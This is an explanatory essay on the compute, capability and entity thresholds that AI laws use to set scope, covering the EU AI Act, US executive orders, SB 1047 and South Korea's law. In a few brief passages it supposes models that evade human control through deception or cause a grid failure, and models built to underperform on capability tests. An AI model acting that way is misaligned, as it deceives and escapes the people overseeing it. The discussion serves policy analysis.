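# Compute and capability thresholds that separate systemic AI risk from individual misuse

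## What a scope threshold is and what it separates

A scope threshold is the written test that decides which models, or which developers, a law covers. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence usually apply to only a few models. A model that sorts a shop's emails may use much the same technology as one that can plan a cyberattack, so legislators who want safety duties for the second need a test that excludes the first. Since 2023 the usual measure has been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP (a one with 25 zeros). President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used 10^26.

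"Frontier model" is the common name for the most capable general-purpose models, but the phrase doesn't specify where the frontier begins. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain that if a legislature uses such a phrase without defining it, some companies overcomply out of caution, while others unintentionally undercomply and are punished for it. The ambiguity also harms the public through weaker protection and lawsuits over what the rule covers.

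*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to set the scope of regulation, and a useful compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what anyone can measure. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users is easy to count and roughly tracks what the legislators were worried about, though presumably a platform doesn't become dangerous at exactly 45 million.

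### Compute, capability, money and harm

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. The 2023 executive order had one in addition to its compute figure, since part of its definition depended on whether a model could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An entity threshold depends on the developer's revenue or spending. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a newly trained model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million, which in practice limited it to very rich developers. A harm threshold is an amount of damage, such as 50 people killed or seriously injured. US state laws on frontier models use figures like this to define catastrophic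 risk.

A harm threshold tells a developer already covered by the law which dangers to look for. It doesn't identify the covered models on its own, so drafters tend to combine it with one of the other tests. They can also define scope without using compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it trails the best in the world by a year or less across a wide range of benchmarks (standardised tests).

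Developers also use capability thresholds, but to decide when a safeguard becomes necessary rather than whom a law covers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use, under which a model that reaches a stated level of capability gets stronger security and tighter controls on its release.

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU AI Act, that number alone creates a presumption that the model belongs in the stricter class, where the developer must evaluate it and report serious incidents. The developer can't tell from the FLOP count whether to also block detailed questions about virology. That depends on whether tests find that the model gives real help with a weapon.

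### Large harms, whoever causes them

At this level, the EU AI Act targets systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through the market or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers damage to public health, public security or fundamental rights. US laws and bills refer to catastrophic risk, which is narrower and relies more on numerical thresholds. It means mass casualties, or about a billion dollars of damage, from a listed cause. Help with a biological weapon is a typical listed cause. An equally deadly accident from an unlisted cause is not covered.

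Individual misuse means using an AI system to harm particular victims on a scale below the harm threshold. Examples include cloning a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings and faking a sexual image of a classmate. Legislators mostly leave such cases to criminal law, platform law, liability and use-based rules, which apply to what someone does with an AI system, regardless of the underlying model.

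In "individual misuse," the word "individual" describes the victims and the scale of the harm, not the number of people responsible. The classification depends on the size and cause of the harm. Someone who uses a model to build a biological weapon is therefore on the catastrophic side of the line even if they work alone. Using a chatbot to defraud one customer is individual misuse, even if a company with ten thousand employees does it. If a definition lists loss of control among its causes, a model that evades human control and brings down a power grid could also qualify as catastrophic, even though nobody intended the harm.

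*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the best explanation in this literature of why the size of a harm should change which kind of law applies. Heim and Koessler start with the risk to be countered, then identify which models could pose it. Plausibly, only a small set of highly capable general-purpose models could harm a whole society, so regulators can make some progress against that risk by monitoring models. This works less well for fraud, which people can commit with a small model or no AI at all.

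Heim and Koessler therefore think most AI rules should not depend on compute. Bias in hiring or education comes largely from how an organisation applies a model, so they would regulate it by type of application. Copyright and privacy problems arise with general-purpose models of any size, so they would apply copyright and privacy duties to all of these models. They say tort law and criminal law should "of course" not depend on compute thresholds either.

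Courts may blur this separation somewhat. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues suggest that judges could treat training compute as one sign of whether a harm was foreseeable, which matters in a negligence claim. Their reasoning is that a developer who trains a far larger model has reason to expect that it can do more damage. They cite no case in which a court has reasoned this way.

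### How to count the operations

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a standard approximation gives training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six comes from counting operations. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those N counts the part in use.)

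Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released openly in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so in the same year the model met one government's test but not the other's. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens.

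The other way to estimate training compute is from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they would take longer. Readers often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has covered and a chip's performance to the car's speed.

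Both papers note that the field has no agreed standard for which compute to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data. They report that fine-tuning afterward usually adds around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. The EU AI Act's recitals count everything that enhances the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The choice makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, but it could decide whether a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler leave fine-tuning out partly because it is so small, and partly because the measured link between compute and performance is based on pre-training alone. They also think it is impractical to count, since developers, often at other companies, fine-tune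 the same model many times. Their 1% figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into training after the main run, so the accounting question probably matters more now.

### Compute as a first filter

Computing operations do no harm in themselves, so the case for basing a threshold on them rests on what a regulator can know and how early.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, using the planned number of parameters and amount of data. They have these figures early because training a leading model can use tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan the run in detail. A regulator can therefore ask for notice, and for protection of the model against theft, while the model is still being built. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before training, because the model doesn't exist yet.

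A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because with a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate. The developer can choose which tests to run, or build a model that does badly on the tests but well at the thing they are meant to measure. Capability tests can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but a failed attempt to bring the skill out may only mean that the testers phrased the question badly. Heim and Koessler make these points, as do Pistillo and colleagues. In practice, a regulator who relied on capability tests alone would have to test every model to find out which ones needed testing.

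Cost also keeps a student project or a small start-up from crossing such a threshold by accident. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. The full cost is far higher, because they use a rental price they call optimistic and leave out staff and everything except the final run. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said developing GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and outside estimates put its training compute at only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that the regulatory burden stays narrow because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year.

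Outsiders could in principle verify how much compute a developer uses, since cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour and could report the totals without seeing anything secret about the model. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is right, or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. For now, regulators largely rely on developers' own reports.

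These arguments support using compute to decide which developers to look at, but not to measure danger, as its defenders acknowledge. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with loss (the model's error on its training task), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and the last depends on things no developer controls, such as how many people want to do harm and how well hospitals and power companies can cope. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and say its link to risk is both the metric's most important feature and its most disputed. Critics can point to many small models that outperform larger ones.

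Heim and Koessler argue that a cheap, crude test should trigger only duties that cost little and can be undone, and that expensive or lasting duties should wait for a better test. Crossing a compute threshold should therefore oblige a developer to notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. They allow one exception, for precautions such as strong cybersecurity during training, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion and describe the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a useful pre-screen at the training stage but objects that it does not govern what happens to a model afterwards.

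I.e. the argument is comparative. It holds if the other available first tests are worse, even if compute isn't very good.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A scope threshold can be over-inclusive, covering models that pose no serious danger. This burdens their developers and leaves the regulator with too many reports to read. It can also be under-inclusive and miss a dangerous model, which exposes the public to harm. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

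Heim and Koessler described the options for a compute threshold as of 2024. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered models below the frontier, leaving a wide margin of safety but creating much unnecessary paperwork. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered the leading models at the time. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only models more powerful than any then known, whose capabilities were the least predictable, with some chance that a risky model already existed below it. The number of models above a low threshold can grow quickly. Pistillo and colleagues report that two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time they wrote.

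Both worries shaped California's SB 1047. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, or if the developer used enough compute that one could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Bullock and colleagues read the second criterion as protection against under-inclusion, because better training methods would eventually produce equally capable models with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance criterion and covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million.

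At the time, the added condition excluded nobody, since a run of that size already cost more than $100 million by their estimate. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $19 million in five years, and a developer who made it then would have been outside the bill, however capable the model. The drafters had used "or" to widen the bill's coverage in case the compute threshold became too high, and they used "and" to narrow it in case the threshold became too low.

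Both kinds of ageing happen at once, so it is hard to say even whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower it. But better algorithms and cheaper hardware also let smaller developers build such models, so a fixed or lower threshold covers companies and universities with few lawyers, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that a society may get better at coping with a given capability, so a model that deserved scrutiny one year may not need it a few years later.

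Compute thresholds can become outdated, as they did when the United States restricted supercomputer exports in the 1990s. The controls defined supercomputers by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the unit of measurement itself became outdated, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to Bullock and colleagues.

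## The 2023 US executive order and the 10^26 line

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, seems to have been written with this problem in mind. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers must report, and to update the definition regularly. The threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the Secretary had issued the first definition.

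### What developers had to report

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". These companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers. They also had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), how they guarded the weights, and the results of red-teaming, i.e. tests in which people deliberately attack a model to find its flaws.

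The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests apparently had no results to report. These provisions also did not require a company to get approval before training or releasing a model. Heim and Koessler think a crude threshold can justify light, reversible duties like these.

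The definition of a dual-use foundation model was mostly about capability. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. In notes for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained the clause about easy modification by pointing out that training such a model costs tens of millions of dollars, but training away its safeguards afterwards costs only a few hundred. The definition also covered models with safeguards, presumably for the same reason.

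Companies could check before training whether a model would cross the compute threshold. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, the reporting duties applied only to models that both posed a serious risk and met the technical conditions. Most AI systems would therefore be exempt, though the government had discretion to widen the conditions. The order counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, which presumably stopped developers from avoiding the duties by switching between them.

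### The threshold for computing clusters

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whether or not they trained a model on it. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in a single data centre connected at over 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second is a speed, whereas 10^26 is a total. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100s, the chip in Heim and Koessler's example. A cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, at its rated speed, and in five weeks at a third of that speed, which is closer to real conditions. The two thresholds therefore fit together reasonably well, because the government would learn which sites could complete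 a reportable training run in a couple of months and could ask questions if a site's owner reported none. A developer could still avoid the cluster threshold by splitting the chips between two data centres.

The order told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary settled on a better test, a model counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the order's cluster threshold. A foreign customer could have exceeded 10^26 operations on a smaller cluster, by training for longer, without meeting this definition.

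### A threshold a thousand times lower for biology

For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, a run of that size costs about $70,000. A thousand A100s could do it in under four days at full rated speed. So this threshold, unlike the general one, could cover a university laboratory.

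The White House did not explain either number in the order, but the case for a separate biological threshold is fairly easy to reconstruct. A general chatbot spends most of its training compute on material unrelated to viruses, while a model trained on genomes spends nearly all of it on biology. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates chatbots from biological design tools because their capabilities and risks differ. Someone planning an attack might use a chatbot to gather information and plan it. A regulator can learn very little about a design tool from a threshold calibrated on chatbots. The order also commissioned the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study how AI could increase biological risks, including the risks from models trained on biological data.

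None of this explains why the threshold was 10^23 rather than 10^22 or 10^24. The threshold also fits awkwardly with the order's definition. By the standard approximation, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. A biological model could reach the same compute with fewer parameters and more data, and it might have no use outside biology. If Covington was right that a model had to meet both tests, some of the models the lower threshold seems designed for would not have met the definition. But the reporting clause covers "any model" above the threshold, so a company would have been unwise to rely on Covington's reading.

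### What became of the order, and of the number

When Biden signed the order, no released model had crossed 10^26 operations. According to the data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model released in 2023, used about half that amount. The threshold therefore exempted every model already on the market and gave the government notice of the next generation. That may have been the intention, but the order doesn't state it.

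President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The first released model above 10^26 was reportedly Grok 3, which came out the following month from Elon Musk's xAI. If so, the general threshold never covered a released model while the order was in force. It may still have had some effect, because companies also had to report planned and ongoing training.

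The 10^26 FLOP threshold outlasted the executive order. In its last days, the Biden administration had also proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that used the same figure to identify "controlled models". California, New York and Illinois later used it in state laws, and South Korea adopted it too. Under the order, a cabinet secretary was supposed to replace the figure and keep it up to date, but the later legislation made it a fixed term.

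### How a fixed threshold drifts

Kumar and Manning report that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is only a tenth of the frontier's compute about a year and a half later. They cite Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of AI models, which counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months.

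Their forecast to 2028 starts from the total compute available for AI. One earlier forecast had this growing 3.4 times a year, while training compute has historically grown 6.3 times a year. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, a choice they admit is subjective, and got growth of about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models and to experiments.

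Next they divided the training compute between large and small models. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models in each tenfold size class together received roughly ten times as much compute as those in the class below. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra. They let the largest training run take between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute. They then drew models at random from each size class until they had used up its compute, and repeated this process a thousand times.

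The table gives the median results, with the range containing 90% of the simulations in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year, while the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Kumar and Manning's forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
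| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above each fixed threshold rises by more each year, although the percentage growth slows. In the table, the median count is 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. To keep the number of models above the threshold at about 25, a regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years.

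Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to "predict" the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The match for the end of 2024 is better evidence, since the method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch had found 24. However, they had supplied the size of that year's largest model as an input, and several of the other inputs rest on six or seven annual data points.

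The counts also differ from the number of models a law would cover. The data include only notable models, such as those with many citations, many users or a high training cost, so smaller models are probably undercounted. But a law may exempt models released only in another country, or those released before its duties began. Companies that modify someone else's model might also need to comply, but the forecast leaves them out.

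### Fixed or relative thresholds

One way to stop the list from growing is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's sketch, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. Developers then have extra reporting duties for any model they train in the next three months that is at least one-tenth as large.

In the forecast, the relative threshold covers a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A narrower band, a factor of about three, covers six to eight. These figures are best compared with the number of new models above a fixed threshold each year, rather than the running total. For 10^26, the medians imply about 17 new models in 2026 and about 34 in 2028. The relative threshold would therefore roughly halve the regulator's new work by 2028, which is useful, but a smaller reduction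 than comparing 15 with the running total of 81 would suggest.

The stability is also largely built into the method. The largest run and the compute left for models near it are both shares of the same total, so both grow with it, and the count hardly changes unless those shares do. In the real data, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024 the method gives 31, because the largest model in the data that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was no bigger than the previous year's largest and much of the field had caught up.

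A worse problem is that a larger model elsewhere can put a model outside the band without making it any less capable. Suppose the leading model used 10^26 FLOP and a rival has just trained one with 5 × 10^25, which is well within the band. If the leader then trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the rival's next model, again at 5 × 10^25, falls outside it. If that model can help a novice build a biological weapon, the leader's larger model doesn't make it safer, except perhaps by helping people defend themselves.

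Kumar and Manning say the choice between a fixed threshold and one that moves with the frontier depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. One argument for a moving threshold is that nobody has experience with the newest and largest models, so testing them probably teaches a regulator more than testing another model of a familiar size. For mass-casualty harms, though, the risk depends on what the model can do, which favours a fixed threshold.

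A fixed threshold is also easier to comply with because a developer needs to know only its own training compute. A relative threshold depends on the size of another developer's largest run, which companies often keep secret. Resetting the relative threshold every three months gives developers some warning, but a training run can last longer than that.

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or cover fewer models. Combining the two approaches seems sensible, with simple notification required above a fixed threshold and expensive evaluations only for models near the frontier. Someone would still need to revise the threshold. Executive Order 14110 gave that job to the Commerce Secretary, but the order was in force for less than fifteen months.

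### South Korea's extra conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The law keeps the fixed compute threshold but also uses other criteria.

Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes an earlier draft of the decree, which applied the safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also met criteria set by the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister had to consider the state of the technology and the degree of risk. The final decree itself contains conditions of this kind. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by a Korean law firm, a system must reach 10^26 operations in cumulative training compute, use cutting-edge AI technology,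 and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Its provider must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk-management system, and send the results to the minister.

Because a system must meet all the conditions, the extra ones can only shrink the list. The condition about cutting-edge technology might also work as an informal relative threshold. When eighty models exceed 10^26, most will no longer be cutting-edge, and the minister could let them drop out without amending the decree. But the extra conditions create uncertainty for developers, who can calculate their training compute but not whether their technology is cutting-edge or how widely it will affect people's rights.

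The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly describes the decree's threshold as a speed, 10^26 floating-point operations per second. That would be a million times the speed threshold the American order set for computing clusters.

A separate part of the law covers "high-impact AI", which means systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in one of the listed uses, regardless of training compute. These uses include recruitment and loan screening, energy, healthcare, nuclear power and transport. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, CSET's English translation of the law, contains part of this list and also an entry for the assessment of school pupils. Providers must work out in advance whether their product is high-impact, and can ask the minister to decide. If it is, they must plan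 how to manage risk and explain the system, protect users, provide human supervision, and keep records for five years.

So a small model that screens loan applications can be subject to rules that don't apply to a huge general-purpose model, and a huge model used for loans can be subject to both the rules for that use and the rules for huge models. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar division.

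The second set may be nearly empty for now. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports the government's view that no domestic service yet counts as high-impact, though highly autonomous vehicles could in future. Companies already use AI in hiring, so the government's view seems to depend on treating a system as high-impact only if it makes decisions without human intervention. The government has also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines or carrying out ordinary investigations, except in serious cases such as loss of life. Before the decree was final, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticised the Act for "blunt regulatory triggers". ITIF is a Washington think tank that tends to oppose heavy technology regulation. The extra conditions make the compute threshold less blunt, but they also make its application harder to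 predict.

### The secret threshold of 2026

The US federal government has since moved away from compute. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, creates a category of "covered frontier models" without a numerical threshold. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the defence of government secrets, decides how good a model has to be to be covered, after consulting other officials.

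The order followed the appearance of models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities far better than people, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should apply only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to each new version of an existing model. This is loosely a relative test, based on capability rather than compute.

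The steps that follow designation are voluntary. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. An earlier version set the period at 90 days. Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a release. The order also states that nothing in that section of it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

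A capability threshold fixes some of the faults of the 10^26 line. It doesn't go out of date when developers learn to do more with less compute, and it can cover a small model with a dangerous skill. Keeping the test classified also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to do badly on it. But developers can no longer work out for themselves whether they are covered. The order lets them ask the government about a model under development, and they have to take the answer largely on trust. Outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST.

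The new threshold is also narrower. The concerns of the 2023 order included models that could help a novice build a biological weapon. Under the new order, such a model wouldn't be a covered frontier model if it had no special hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

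The agencies' deadline was 1 August. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still not public in mid-October and that it remained unclear which models it covered. Conner doubts that the system is as voluntary as it looks. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this may not feel free to refuse a review.

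The order relies on existing criminal law to deal with people who misuse AI. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, under the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Those statutes apply whether the hacker used a covered frontier model or a small one running on a laptop.

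## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption and a capability test

The EU AI Act also uses capability to decide which developers face its strictest duties for general-purpose models, but unlike the NSA's test, its rules are public. These duties apply if a model is about as capable as the best in the world. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is this capable, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

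The classification rules are in *Article 3*, *Article 51* and *Article 52* of the Act. Their wording leaves a lot open, so on 18 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set out its interpretation in the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It has promised to review them as technology changes and developers gain experience.

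### How the Act defines the stricter class

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. This definition has no numeric threshold, so the Commission added one. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

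The number is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and neither is one that only plays chess or models the weather. A smaller model could still qualify if it were unusually versatile.

Providers of most general-purpose models have fairly light duties. The heavier duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class that depends on two more definitions in Article 3. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to those capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through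 the companies and products that build on the model.

The test of high-impact capabilities resembles the relative threshold that Kumar and Manning sketch, except that it compares what models can do rather than how much compute went into them. The Commission expects the required level of capability to change over time.

*Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives a wide range of examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy). Scam messages and faked sexual images are often illegal, so in principle the term could cover harms to individuals that fall outside American definitions of catastrophic risk. However, the risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a three-year-old model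 can write the same scam message, the risk arguably isn't specific to the most advanced models, even if many people lose money.

### The presumption, and how to contest it

Article 51 puts a model in the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, measured with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act leaves it to the Commission to specify these tools. The Commission had not done so when it wrote its guidelines, which made the presumption at 10^25 FLOP the main practical test. *Recital 111* describes compute more modestly, as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

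A provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then, so the Commission may learn about a model months before it exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the compute used, because later training could take the model over the threshold.

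When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It can try to show that the model won't match the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also wants to know about the architecture, the data, the training methods and the tools the model will use, and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. To succeed, the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

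A provider must comply with the stricter duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends a draft decision so that the provider can respond.

A provider may also concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. Even if the model refuses to discuss nerve agents, the Commission considers that it still poses the risk, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing it. This seems right, because safeguards are cheap to train away, as Scharre pointed out, and if they were enough for an exemption, nobody would be checking whether they still worked.

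The right to contest could also help when the threshold has become too low. Most of the models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 presumably won't match the most capable models, so their providers could use the relative definition to rebut the presumption. But Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally". If dozens of providers succeeded, the presumption would be wrong more often than right, and changing the threshold would make more sense than hearing each case.

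### Designation below the threshold

A provider can still face the stricter duties if its model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, if it finds capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The first are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission can also infer from cost, time or energy use (*Annex XIII*, as copied by the compliance firm Prighter). The next are the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The rest concern the model's reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered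 business users in the Union have access to it. The number of registered end-users also counts, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

A model with 10,000 business users meets one criterion for the stricter class, but the Commission still has to make an overall judgement. User numbers measure how widely a model is used, which compute doesn't. A mediocre model built into the software of 10,000 companies can make the same mistake in all of them at once, even if it couldn't help anyone make a weapon. The American executive order of 2023 had no comparable test.

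Autonomy could matter more as developers build agents, AI systems that act on their surroundings as well as answer questions. The AI Act Service Desk explains, in the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it gets designated. A model trained with modest compute could therefore enter the stricter class because of what it can do with a web browser and a code editor.

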